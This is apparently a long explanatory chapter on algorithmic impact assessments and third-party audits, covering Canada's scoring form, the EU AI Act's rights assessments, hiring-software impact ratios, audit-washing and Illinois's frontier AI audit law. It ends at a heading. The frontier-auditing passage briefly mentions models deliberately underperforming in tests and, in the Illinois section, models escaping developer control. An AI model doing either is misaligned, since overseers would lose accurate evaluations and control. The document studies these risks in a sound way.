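A department completes the form at the start of the design phase, when the result can still influence the design, and again just before the system goes into use, to check that the answers match what the team built. It publishes the second version on a government website. It must then review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

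At the first stage, a team may not yet know what data it will use or how the algorithm will work. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets the least credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but incautious for risk questions, because the department records the lowest possible risk.

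If the team cannot answer a few questions that would have contributed six of the same system's 90 risk points, the score falls to 84, or just under 50%. The system then moves from Level III to Level II, which carries fewer duties, even though the team has done no mitigation and knows less about the system.

The opposite rule, choosing the highest-scoring option, would give departments a reason to find out the answer. It would also put many projects at Level III or IV at the start, because nobody had designed anything yet. That is a fair reason for leniency in the first assessment, but a much weaker one in the second, when the system exists and the department is about to use it on people. The instructions don't distinguish between the two assessments, though they do say that a department should answer every question so that the score is accurate and be ready to produce evidence.

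### Peer review of the answers

From Level II upwards, someone other than the project team has to check the form. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the department needs at least one expert at Levels II and III and at least two at Level IV, who must produce at least two independent reports. Experts can come from government, universities, civil society organisations or private firms, and they normally need five years of relevant work experience. Between them they should cover technical and ethical questions. Under the 2023 directive, a department could instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

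The reviewers first compare the answers in the assessment with the department's documents and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them, since every later requirement depends on the level. They then examine the data, fairness, privacy, security and the model, and classify their concerns as major or minor. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. Reviewers should have access to the model "where possible", but they don't have to reproduce its results.

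This is a form of third-party audit if the reviewers come from outside both the department and the system's developer, but the department under review chooses them and may pay them. The guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest, asks the department to document it and keep it fair, and warns against departments trading reviews. The department must publish the full report or a plain-language summary before launch. It also writes a response, which it is encouraged but not required to publish. A senior official considers both documents before launch, and the guide gives the reviewers no veto.

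Peer review can correct an answer that understates the risk, but Level I systems don't need a review, so a score that is too low can exempt a system from being checked. Suppose a system deserves 46 points, which is 27% and Level II, but the team answers "unknown" to questions worth four of those points. The score becomes 42, or 25%, which puts the system at Level I, where no expert has to look at the form.

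### Assessments without a score

Article 27 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which has no points or levels. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for managing critical infrastructure are exempt.

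The text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* lists six things that the assessment must contain. A bank with a new credit-scoring system, for example, would have to describe:

- where in its lending process it will use the system;
- for how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, perhaps including recent immigrants with no credit history;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, such as wrongful refusals;
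- how staff will oversee the system;
- what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how customers can complain.

The bank then sends the completed template to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 requires the bank to notify the authority of the results before first using the system, but not to wait for approval. The bank must also update the information when something changes. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's developer, which the Act calls the provider.

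None of this is in force yet. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027. Under the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act's high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market or in use by that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring system without ever assessing it, as long as the system's design did not change significantly.

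The template is not final either. In November 2026 the European Commission opened a draft to public comment until 15 January 2027 and invited deployers to try it on their own systems (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), the Spanish consumer federation CECU had already criticised the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The Act's preamble suggests involving the people affected (*Proposing PaFRIA*, a proposal for a more participatory assessment), but Article 27 does not require it.

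An assessment can judge severity without adding up points. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for EU-funded research projects, as advice rather than official guidance. Researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), they do not turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights. A serious threat to privacy therefore remains visible even if the project threatens no other right, whereas in Canada's total, low scores in other areas could offset it. But separate ratings don't produce a single result that can automatically trigger duties, so somebody has to decide what a "high" rating for one right should lead to.

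*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) describes the June 2022 version of Microsoft's template for developers. Microsoft's internal standard requires an assessment for every AI system the company develops, with a review before development starts. Most of the questions call for written answers. In one table, for instance, the team lists each group with a stake in the system and how that group could benefit or suffer. Other sections cover misuse, uses that Microsoft doesn't support, the consequences of failure and the suitability of the data. Written answers let a product team describe a problem that no multiple-choice question would have covered, but the team works from intended uses, before any customer has used the product on real people.

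The Ada Lovelace Institute's design for medical images gives a role to patients, the public and a committee that can refuse access to the images. The institute developed the template through interviews with company staff, researchers and specialists in impact assessment, according to *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024). The committee has power over applicants because it controls images they need. A department that already holds its own data, or a bank that has already bought its software, faces no such committee.

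### Do the forms help people foresee harm?

Governments and companies have published many more assessment forms than tests of them. Bogucka and colleagues cite a review that had found 38 methods by 2021, and note that designers rarely publish evaluations of their methods.

Johnson and Heidari ran one of the few comparisons of these forms. In March 2023 they gave 38 students in an elective course on AI and society a role-playing exercise in one 80-minute online class. The students worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and one or two representatives of the people the product would affect. Each team used Canada's form, Microsoft's form or one from the US Chief Information Officers Council, a body of federal technology officials. Half the students assessed a lifelike video chatbot for general use, and the other half assessed a version that would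 interview job applicants. Everyone answered the same questions about risks before and after filling in the form.

The students' views shifted moderately. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, while excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. The responsibility they assigned to machine-learning experts rose from 4.24 to 4.50. Half the students changed their minds about which of seven values, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Afterwards, more students suggested concrete remedies, and some raised effects on people who would never use the product, such as those who might lose their jobs.

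The harms students noticed depended partly on which form they used. Five students who used Microsoft's template listed stereotyping among their main concerns afterwards, and nobody with another form did. Several students with the US form worried about harm to children, and only that form had a question about children. This is good evidence that a question about a specific harm can draw attention to it. It also suggests that a team may overlook a harm that its form leaves out.

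The students criticized both open and closed questions. Answers to open questions depended on the respondent's imagination, and yes-or-no questions left out important detail. Students who used Canada's form found the scores hard to interpret, and one wanted to see which answers would have lowered the result. Another noticed that many of its mitigation questions were about whether a procedure existed, without any standard for what it should contain. A department could therefore earn points for a weak safeguard. One student wanted questions about accessibility and about which groups the system might harm most. Canada has since added accessibility questions.

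Many students said they had too little information about the product, and some did not understand the legal terms. All three forms also worked less well for the general-purpose chatbot, because a team cannot easily list the people a system will affect when customers decide how to use it.

The study can't show which form is best, because Johnson and Heidari ran no tests of statistical significance and the groups were tiny. For example, average concern rose by 0.42 with the US form and 0.08 with Canada's, but with 12 students in each group, that difference is only four rating points in total. No group discussed the product without a form, so the discussion itself may have caused some of the change. The study also measured only what students thought, not the quality of their completed assessments, and there was no real product for them to change.

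In later work, Bogucka and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs designed a report template with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts, revising it until new participants stopped raising significant problems. They used it to write a report on an app that supports people in meetings. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts then compared this report with a baseline that followed the typical structure of existing assessments. These participants found the new report more complete and broader in the effects it covered, but rated both reports as highly adaptable to other uses and readers.

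This tests the document's quality in the eyes of people who might use it. The participants judged a finished report, so we cannot infer whether a busy team would fill in the template equally well, or whether the app's developers changed anything. Some researchers are trying to make the task less dependent on the team's imagination. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a paper on "responsible AI" work in companies, describes tools that use large language models to suggest possible harms. Such a tool could suggest harms that a fixed form omits, but the team would still have to judge which were realistic.

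### Measured impacts and the harms people experience

The main criticism in Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* is that an "impact" is something people construct in order to assess it. Somebody has to decide which effects count, how to measure them and how large they must be to matter. The resulting measure stands in for the harm that people experience, but the two can differ. Those who choose the measure are often not those who suffer the harm, so they may not notice the difference. A better list of questions would not answer this criticism.

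Suppose a benefits agency uses software to pick out claims for extra checks. On Canada's form, the agency would describe how long the effects of a decision last and whether they are reversible. If it pays most delayed claims in full within six weeks, it could truthfully describe the effect as brief and reversible. A claimant who borrowed money for rent, missed a medical appointment and decided never to apply again might disagree. The assessment could therefore miss much of the harm even if every answer on the form were correct.

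The best reply is that nobody can hold an agency to account for harm in general. A claimant who wants the agency to change its software needs a definite claim, such as that delays last longer than six weeks or fall mainly on disabled people, and that requires agreeing on something to measure. The agency can also improve its measures, for example by counting missed rent if claimants say that is the real damage. Data & Society accepts much of this. Its researchers want to keep impact assessment, but with measures that stay close to people's experience and that affected communities help define.

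I find the reply convincing as a defence of measurement, but not of every form.

An algorithmic impact assessment depends on affected people being able to get a measure changed, but a Canadian department can get the full deduction from its impact score without consulting any of them.

### The limits of assessing one's own system

In all of these schemes, the organisation responsible for the system writes the first account of its effects. This makes sense because its staff know the system better than an outsider who arrives after launch, and they can still change the design before the organisation has spent much money on it.

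The organisation that completes the assessment also benefits from a mild result. In Canada, the department answers the questions itself, and a lower score gives it fewer duties. Many answers require judgement, and even an honest team that believes in its project will tend to resolve doubts in the project's favour, as happened with the Nimrod. Publication lets critics challenge only what the department wrote down.

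People who assess an algorithm's impact need relevant skills as well as good intentions. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, draws on interviews with developers, deployers and experts in fields such as policing, asylum and recruitment. There were 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. None of the developers or deployers interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, although some also looked for bias.

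The interviews took place between the summer of 2024 and early 2025, long before the EU duty applied, so these organisations were not breaking the rule. Several expected the AI Act to help them build better systems. But the finding suggests that many deployers will face the new template with little relevant experience. They will also depend on the developer for much of their information. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system, for example, may be unable to find out which applicants the developer left out of its tests.

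An organisation may decide the assessment doesn't apply to it. The AI Act lets a developer classify a system in a high-risk field as not high-risk if, for example, it performs only "a preparatory task" and does not materially influence the decision. The developer makes this judgement itself and registers it in an EU database. FRA found that people interviewed about the same system sometimes disagreed about its classification.

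One of the agency's examples is software that analyses an asylum seeker's speech to help establish their country of origin. A developer might classify this as preparatory because an official makes the final decision, and the authority using the software would then not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. But if the software is wrong and the official trusts it, the applicant could lose the chance of asylum.

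## How does a third-party audit work?

A third-party auditor has less reason than the system's project team to want a favorable result. But auditors usually depend on the audited company for information, and often for payment.

### The steps of an audit

Lam, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, describe a procedure modelled on financial auditing. They work at BABL AI, a firm that has used the procedure for audits under New York City's law on hiring software. For a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, an audit along these lines would have seven steps:

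1. **Scope.** The auditor uses a questionnaire or interviews to find out what the software does, who uses it and which version to examine.
2. **Criterion.** The auditor turns the law or standard into conditions that evidence can settle. Lam and colleagues use 14 for hiring software, covering the comparison of groups, the company's governance and its assessment of risks.
3. **Access.** The company provides documents and data, and lets the auditor question staff or test the software.
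4. **Evidence.** The auditor reviews the company's test results and policies, then checks that they are genuine, for instance by watching an employee repeat a calculation.
5. **Finding.** The auditor decides whether the company has met each condition and forms an overall opinion.
6. **Report.** The company may correct factual errors, and the auditor then publishes the results and the opinion.
7. **Follow-up.** Someone checks whether the company fixed the problems, and repeats the audit when the software changes.

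Lam and colleagues' own procedure ends with a certificate rather than a follow-up.

An auditor can either test the software ("direct assessment") or check the tests that the company has run on its own product ("indirect verification"). Lam and colleagues base their procedure on verification, which is cheaper for a company with many algorithms and its own testing team. They acknowledge that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping.

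Software that selects far fewer women than men could also pass, provided that the company had measured the gap properly, assessed the risks and put someone in charge of them. The 14 conditions require the company to define its data, calculate the differences between groups and disclose them, but none sets a maximum difference. The certificate would be accurate, but a job applicant could easily misunderstand it. Financial auditors have a similar problem, known as the "expectations gap", because the public tends to think that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise less than that.

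### Outputs, workings, procedures and principles

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, classifies audits by what the auditor examines. Its 2022 discussion paper, *Auditing algorithms*, distinguishes between empirical audits of outputs, technical audits of a system's workings and governance audits of an organisation's procedures. Ethics-based audits, which compare an organisation's conduct with a set of ethical principles, are a further type. The table applies all four to software that removes hate speech from a social media platform.

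| Object of the audit | What the auditor does | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Sets up simulated users who post hateful, harmless and ambiguous messages | Which messages the software wrongly removes or leaves up |
| Workings | Examines the training data, the code and the goal that the developers optimised for | Why the software makes those mistakes |
| Procedures | Compares the platform's definition of hate speech with the law, and checks when a person reviews a decision | Whether anyone is likely to catch the mistakes |
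| Ethical principles | Compares the platform's conduct with the principles it has adopted | Whether the platform keeps its promises |

Testing a system's outputs can reveal a problem but rarely its cause. Someone who searched the hotel website Trivago could have noticed that the cheapest room was not at the top. Australia's competition regulator found the cause by inspecting the ranking algorithm, which favoured hotels that paid Trivago a higher commission.

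Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, defines an ethics-based audit as a structured check of whether an organisation's past or present behaviour is consistent with predefined principles. Often the principles are the organisation's own, as in the audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, which funded Mökander's research. An audit of this kind can show where a company fails to do what it promised, but a company that promises little can pass easily.

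Privacy reviews in the United States show the danger of measuring a company against its own goals. When the Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to commission an outside assessment of this kind. According to *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a paper from the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times in the same period.

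### Working out an impact ratio

Audits of hiring software often report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. A ratio of 1 means that both groups have the same rate. Suppose that two employers use the same software:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 ÷ 50 = 0.60 |
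| Employer B | 120 of 400 (30%) | 128 of 400 (32%) | 30 ÷ 32 = 0.94 |
| Both together | 170 of 500 (34%) | 158 of 500 (31.6%) | 31.6 ÷ 34 = 0.93 |

At Employer A, women's selection rate is 60% of men's. At Employer B, women are selected at a slightly higher rate than men, so the ratio there is men's rate divided by women's. Employer B supplies 800 of the 1,000 applicants, so its results dominate the total. An auditor who pooled the data would report a ratio of 0.93, and readers would not learn about the disparity at Employer A.

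A significance test on the pooled data would also miss the problem. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap as large as Employer A's would arise by chance about one time in 250. A gap as large as the pooled one would arise about four times in ten, so an auditor would have no reason to investigate it.

Pooling is legitimate when individual employers have few applicants, because combining their data gives the auditor enough to draw some conclusions about the software. An employer that selected 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women would also have a ratio of 0.60, but with so few applicants, a gap that large would arise by chance more often than not. The auditor can still publish separate results for every employer that has enough applicants.

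The usual benchmark for the ratio is the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. Employer A fails this test, while Employer B and the pooled data pass. The threshold was a rule of thumb, since a smaller gap can matter when there are many applicants and a larger one can be due to chance when there are few.

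Software can pass and still put many people at a disadvantage. If it selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.84, but it would have selected 800 more women at the men's rate.

The result also depends on how the auditor groups the applicants. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of four groups, and the software selects 40 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 36 Black women. The ratio is 0.96 both when the auditor compares men with women and when the auditor compares Black with white applicants. But Black women's rate is 72% of the highest rate, which is below four-fifths.

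The auditor must also decide what counts as being selected. Lam and colleagues give the example of software that displays candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact those on the first. If the software marks 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women as suitable, the ratio is 1. If its first page shows 15 of those men and 5 of those women, the ratio for appearing on that page is 0.33. The second ratio is probably closer to what the applicants experience.

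These ratios don't measure whether the software is valid, meaning whether its scores help predict who will do the job well. Software that picked applicants at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large sample but would be useless. Software that picked the best-qualified men and a random selection of women could also have a ratio of 1, and would be unfair to the best-qualified women. To test validity, an auditor would need data on how people performed in the job. A ratio below 0.80 doesn't prove that the software is invalid either, because the employer may be able to show that it measures something the job requires.

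### What an auditor can miss without inside access

With query-only access, also called black-box access, an auditor can enter inputs and observe outputs but cannot see anything else. For hiring software, the auditor could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. This is a good test for one kind of discrimination, but some questions require more:

- Data on real applicants would show whether the software treats them as it treats the invented ones.
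- Documents could show that the developer had already found a problem and released the software anyway.
- Recruiters could explain whether they follow the rankings, and developers could explain why they chose a particular measure of success.

Even with full access, an auditor cannot try every input, and the findings apply to the system as it was on the day of the test. DRCF notes that some companies retrain their models weekly or even daily, which can introduce new biases after the audit.

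Query-only access is a particular problem for audits of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators had only this access in December 2025. A developer may use its most dangerous models only internally, where the public cannot query them, or give some customers a version with fewer safeguards. A model may also deliberately perform badly in a test, so that its answers understate what it can do.

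Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an auditor had to take on trust. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. One of its first examples, they say, is a review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. At Level 2, which they recommend as the next goal for leading developers, auditors would see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, so they stand to benefit if the field grows. They are still right that auditors need more than public access, because querying a public product cannot test a model that the developer has not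 released.

A major advantage of query-only audits is that the auditor may not need the company's permission. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru could choose their own question and publish whatever they found. An auditor who wants internal data usually has to sign a contract, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can then influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A legal right of access avoids this trade-off. Britain's competition regulator, for example, can demand data and code from a company and compel individuals to attend interviews.

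### When the audited party chooses and pays the auditor

Suppose three firms offer bias audits and one is known to be strict. A company that only needs a certificate has a reason to choose one of the other two, so the strict firm has to relax its standards or lose business. Financial regulators call this "opinion shopping". Lam and colleagues, who compete in this market, warn that little prevents it in AI auditing. They think a firm that adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires takes a commercial risk.

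This can matter even when the auditor is honest, because many audit decisions require judgement, such as whether the evidence is sufficient or whether interviews or job offers should count as selection. An auditor who hopes to be rehired next year may resolve doubts in the client's favour. The client may also narrow the audit's scope before work begins, so that the report is accurate but omits the worst problem.

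Companies routinely pay the accountants who audit their finances, under strict professional rules. This shows that the arrangement can work, but it can also fail. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI would be in a similar position, because only a few companies develop it.

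Lam and colleagues would let the audited party pay the auditor if there are rigorous safeguards. Possible safeguards include a ban on selling other services to the same client, legal liability for false assurance, and having the government select the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would add public disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want other ways of paying for audits, which researchers have tested in experiments outside AI. Banning fees that depend on the result helps, but a company can still hire a different auditor the following year.

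### A prototype from 2026

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to design a standard procedure that outside assessors could use on any AI system. They prefer "assurance" to "audit" because they want assessors to examine how people built a system as well as its results, to start before it is in use and to help improve it. Their prototype has four components:

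- a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a project, from deciding whether to use AI at all to monitoring the finished system;
- interview questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected people;
- a grid for rating both the process and the outcome at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading;
- a template for the final report.

The assessor then gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is for inadequate access, so a company cannot avoid a bad grade by withholding information. The other three are for systems that fall short of baseline expectations, meet them without evidence of best practice, or meet best practice.

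The researchers tested the prototype on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already shut down. They interviewed four employees and revised the prototype based on what they learned. The second was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance and was still in testing. They then interviewed seven people about it. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

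The interviews uncovered problems that no test of outputs would have found. The private firm's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. The team had not consulted its users properly, and a designer described the result as "something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

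The trials tested only part of the method. Kim and colleagues did not collect data, performance results or documentation for either system, so they could not properly test the half of the grid that rates outcomes. An assessor with so little evidence would presumably have to give the lowest grade because of inadequate access. The researchers also did not interview anyone in need of housing, and one user of the tool doubted that such people would understand the questions.

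Most of the experts found the prototype comprehensive and thought trained assessors could use it, but Kim and colleagues had recruited them through professional contacts and referrals. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such a review. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the research centre that helped fund the work. The interviews revealed real problems, which is some evidence of the method's quality, but the study did not measure whether either organisation changed anything. Kim and colleagues say this would require a longer study, in which organisations act on the recommendations and assessors come back to check.

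### Audit-washing and its remedies

"Audit-washing" means using an inadequate audit to make a questionable system look acceptable. The German Marshall Fund argues that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it should have prevented. A certificate may stop customers from asking questions they would have asked about an unaudited product.

The paper's main example is the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018, which was not specifically about algorithms. The auditors were Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a partner at a law firm. In an 89-page report in July 2020, they severely criticised the company, particularly for leaving up certain posts by President Trump. Facebook promised to adopt more, but not all, of their proposals. Civil rights groups complained that the report contained no firm commitments,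 although Murphy later defended the audit's "tangible outcomes".

The Facebook audit is an odd example of audit-washing, because the auditors did not approve of what they found. It shows that auditors can be independent-minded even when the audited company has chosen them, and that a company can commission an audit, receive a damning report and still decide for itself what to do about it. No agreed standard defined what would count as failure, and Facebook faced no penalty.

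One proposed remedy is to publish standards for audits. DRCF says that without commonly agreed standards an audit "cannot provide assurance, only advice". A public standard lets readers see what the auditor checked and compare companies. But companies may influence the standard in their own favour, and Lam and colleagues warn that a very narrow standard can reduce an audit to a checklist. For example, an auditor could correctly report an impact ratio of 0.93 without checking whether the software predicts anything.

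Accreditation would let a public body set minimum qualifications for auditors. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors, that could withdraw accreditation, so an audit firm would have something to lose if it approved bad work. But accreditation does less to reduce the pressure to please clients, and financial auditors had professional qualifications long before Enron collapsed.

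Companies can also decide what auditors see, a problem that guaranteed access would help with. DRCF suggests that regulators could guarantee auditors access, as EU law already does for audits of large online platforms. Brundage and colleagues also propose legal protection for people who test systems in good faith, since researchers who collect data from a website without permission may face legal action. None of the three remedies requires a company to fix what an auditor finds, so somebody must also have the power to act on the report.

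### What state law requires of frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. California and New York rely on published safety frameworks that explain how developers manage severe risks, and on reports of serious incidents. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither state requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Akerman adds that neither has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

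Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Act concerns "catastrophic risk", where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Examples include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

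An auditor in Illinois would check whether the developer:

- published a framework that covers ten required topics, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities and protects unreleased models from theft;
- followed that framework in practice;
- reviewed the framework every year and published reasons for any important change within 30 days;
- published a report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators;
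- sent the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of models;
- avoided materially false statements about these risks and its handling of them.

Suppose a framework commits the developer to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to adding safeguards if the score exceeds a threshold. The auditor would read the unredacted results, check whether the score exceeded the threshold, and check whether any required safeguards were added before release. The auditor would not need to judge whether the threshold was low enough to protect the public. As the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. A developer could apparently raise the threshold, release the model and publish its reasons up to 30 days later without breaking the rule on changes.

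The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", but the Act does not set up an accreditation system. Auditors must also follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which barely exist yet for frontier AI.

The rules on access are stronger. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, although it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The Act doesn't explicitly mention staff interviews, but an auditor would probably need them for the required assessment of the developer's internal controls.

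The final report must include the auditor's methods, any conflicts of interest, any material deviations and a judgment on whether the developer has "substantially complied". Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. The auditor's recommendations are not binding, but if a developer skips the audit or fails to comply with its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

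Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the annual audit does not cover that duty, which is in a separate section of the Act. The auditor would check that the framework explains how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and that staff followed it. The auditor would not have to confirm that the developer reported every incident to the state.

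## What can each method show, and what can it not?

Suppose a council can afford home care for only some of the people who apply. It buys a model that scores and ranks applicants by need, using their application forms and health records. A care officer is supposed to read each file and correct the ranking before the council offers anyone help. The council carries out an algorithmic impact assessment, pays an outside auditor of its choice to test the model, and writes an ethics assurance case. Each of the three supports a different claim, and even if all of them go well, the service could still have serious faults.

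### The strongest claim each method supports

An auditor can show that a system met or missed a given criterion, on given data, at a given time. Here, an auditor might find that, in a test on the records of 1,000 people who applied in 2025, version 2 of the model put at least 80% of those with urgent needs into the top group. That finding would not cover version 3, or the people who apply in 2027. Bogen recommends that auditors name the version they examined and decide before the test which results would cause concern. Otherwise, an auditor who sees a result of 76% could settle on 75% as the pass mark.

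Such a finding is definite because the criterion leaves little to interpretation. Lam and colleagues cite an international standard for assurance work outside finance, under which criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The council's criterion is easy to understand, and two auditors with the same records would get the same answer. But it may be incomplete, because it ignores how long people wait and what happens to those in the lower groups.

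An impact assessment shows which effects its writers considered and what they promised to do about them. The council might have written that the ranking could disadvantage people who describe their needs poorly, and promised that an officer would read every file, but that promise is not evidence that officers do so. Lam and colleagues contrast an audit, which should end in a definite result such as a pass or a fail, with an assessment, which ends in an open-ended list of risks. If a risk is missing from the list, the writers may have ruled it out, overlooked it or preferred not to mention it. Outsiders can rarely tell which, because, as Selbst points out, an assessment relies on information that only the system's creators have. The promises still have some value, since an applicant who later complains can quote them.

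An ethics assurance case makes the broader but conditional claim that using the model is ethically acceptable if the premises are true and the argument is complete. The premises include assumptions as well as claims supported by evidence. The argument is complete if it leaves out nothing that would change the conclusion, such as an affected group or a strong objection. A critic can check the premises one at a time, but no procedure can establish completeness, because nothing in the diagram shows that an objection nobody thought of is missing.

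Zhou and Chen reduce this difficulty by choosing a narrower top claim, that the model meets defined ethical requirements. But a model could meet every requirement and the council could still use it in an unacceptable way.

### Why none of these claims entails the others

Passing the audit doesn't establish that the model's use is acceptable, because the council could still use an accurate ranking to justify cutting the care budget. It also doesn't show that anyone considered the effects on applicants, because an auditor can calculate the percentage without asking whether anyone did.

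A system can have a thorough impact assessment and still fail an audit. The council could correctly predict that the model will be less accurate for some applicants. It could also make a bad decision despite a good assessment, by describing a serious harm accurately and going ahead anyway.

A sound assurance case doesn't guarantee that the model would pass an audit. Suppose the model identifies 78% of the people with urgent needs and the auditor requires 80%. The model would fail, but using it may well be acceptable if officers identified only 55% with the old waiting list and now catch most of the people the model misses. The council could also support this argument with trials and interviews, without a formal impact assessment.

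A careful process plausibly makes a good system more likely. Kim and colleagues rely on this assumption when they rate both how people built a system and what it does. They call the two "complementary but incomplete signals" and have not shown that a better process causes better results. A good impact assessment is therefore a reason to expect a good system, but it can't replace testing the system.

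### Worse accuracy for people with dementia

People with dementia may write on the form that they are managing well, and so get low scores. To test for this, the auditor sends nurses to visit 1,000 applicants, including 100 with dementia, and decide who needs care urgently.

| Applicants | Urgent need, according to the nurses | In the model's top group | Share identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dementia | 200 | 180 | 90% |
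| With dementia | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 250 | 210 | 84% |

The model passes the 80% test even though it misses 20 of the 50 people with dementia who need care urgently. As with the pooled results for two employers, the auditor has to separate the groups to see the difference. Nobody can test every possible group, so somebody has to suspect that the model works less well for people with dementia.

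An impact assessment is a good way to arrive at that suspicion. If the council consults carers, for example, one of them may mention that people with dementia often hide their difficulties. In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues recommend first listing possible harms as broadly as possible, then using the list to choose the groups, data and measures for a bias test. The test results then help to decide which harms matter most. They base this advice on four years of assessments for clients of BABL AI, where Lam and colleagues also work, rather than on a comparison with other methods. Confidentiality agreements prevented the paper from using real assessments as examples.

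Even an auditor who separates the groups can miss the fault. Nurses' visits are expensive, so the auditor might compare the model with officers' past decisions instead. Those officers relied on the same forms, and might have recognised only 33 of the 50 people with dementia as urgent. If the model put 30 of those 33 in the top group, its score for people with dementia would be 91%. If the officers were right about everyone else, the model's score for that group would still be 90%, and the auditor would conclude that it works slightly better for people with dementia. A test of accuracy needs an independent way to find the right answer, and Hasan and colleagues call this the problem of "ground truth".

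An assurance case that follows PRAISE has to include claims about the risks to each affected group. A critical reader can ask for the nurses' results if the case lists people with dementia as a group, but the diagram gives the reader no reason to ask if it lists only "applicants".

### Officers who follow the ranking without reading the file

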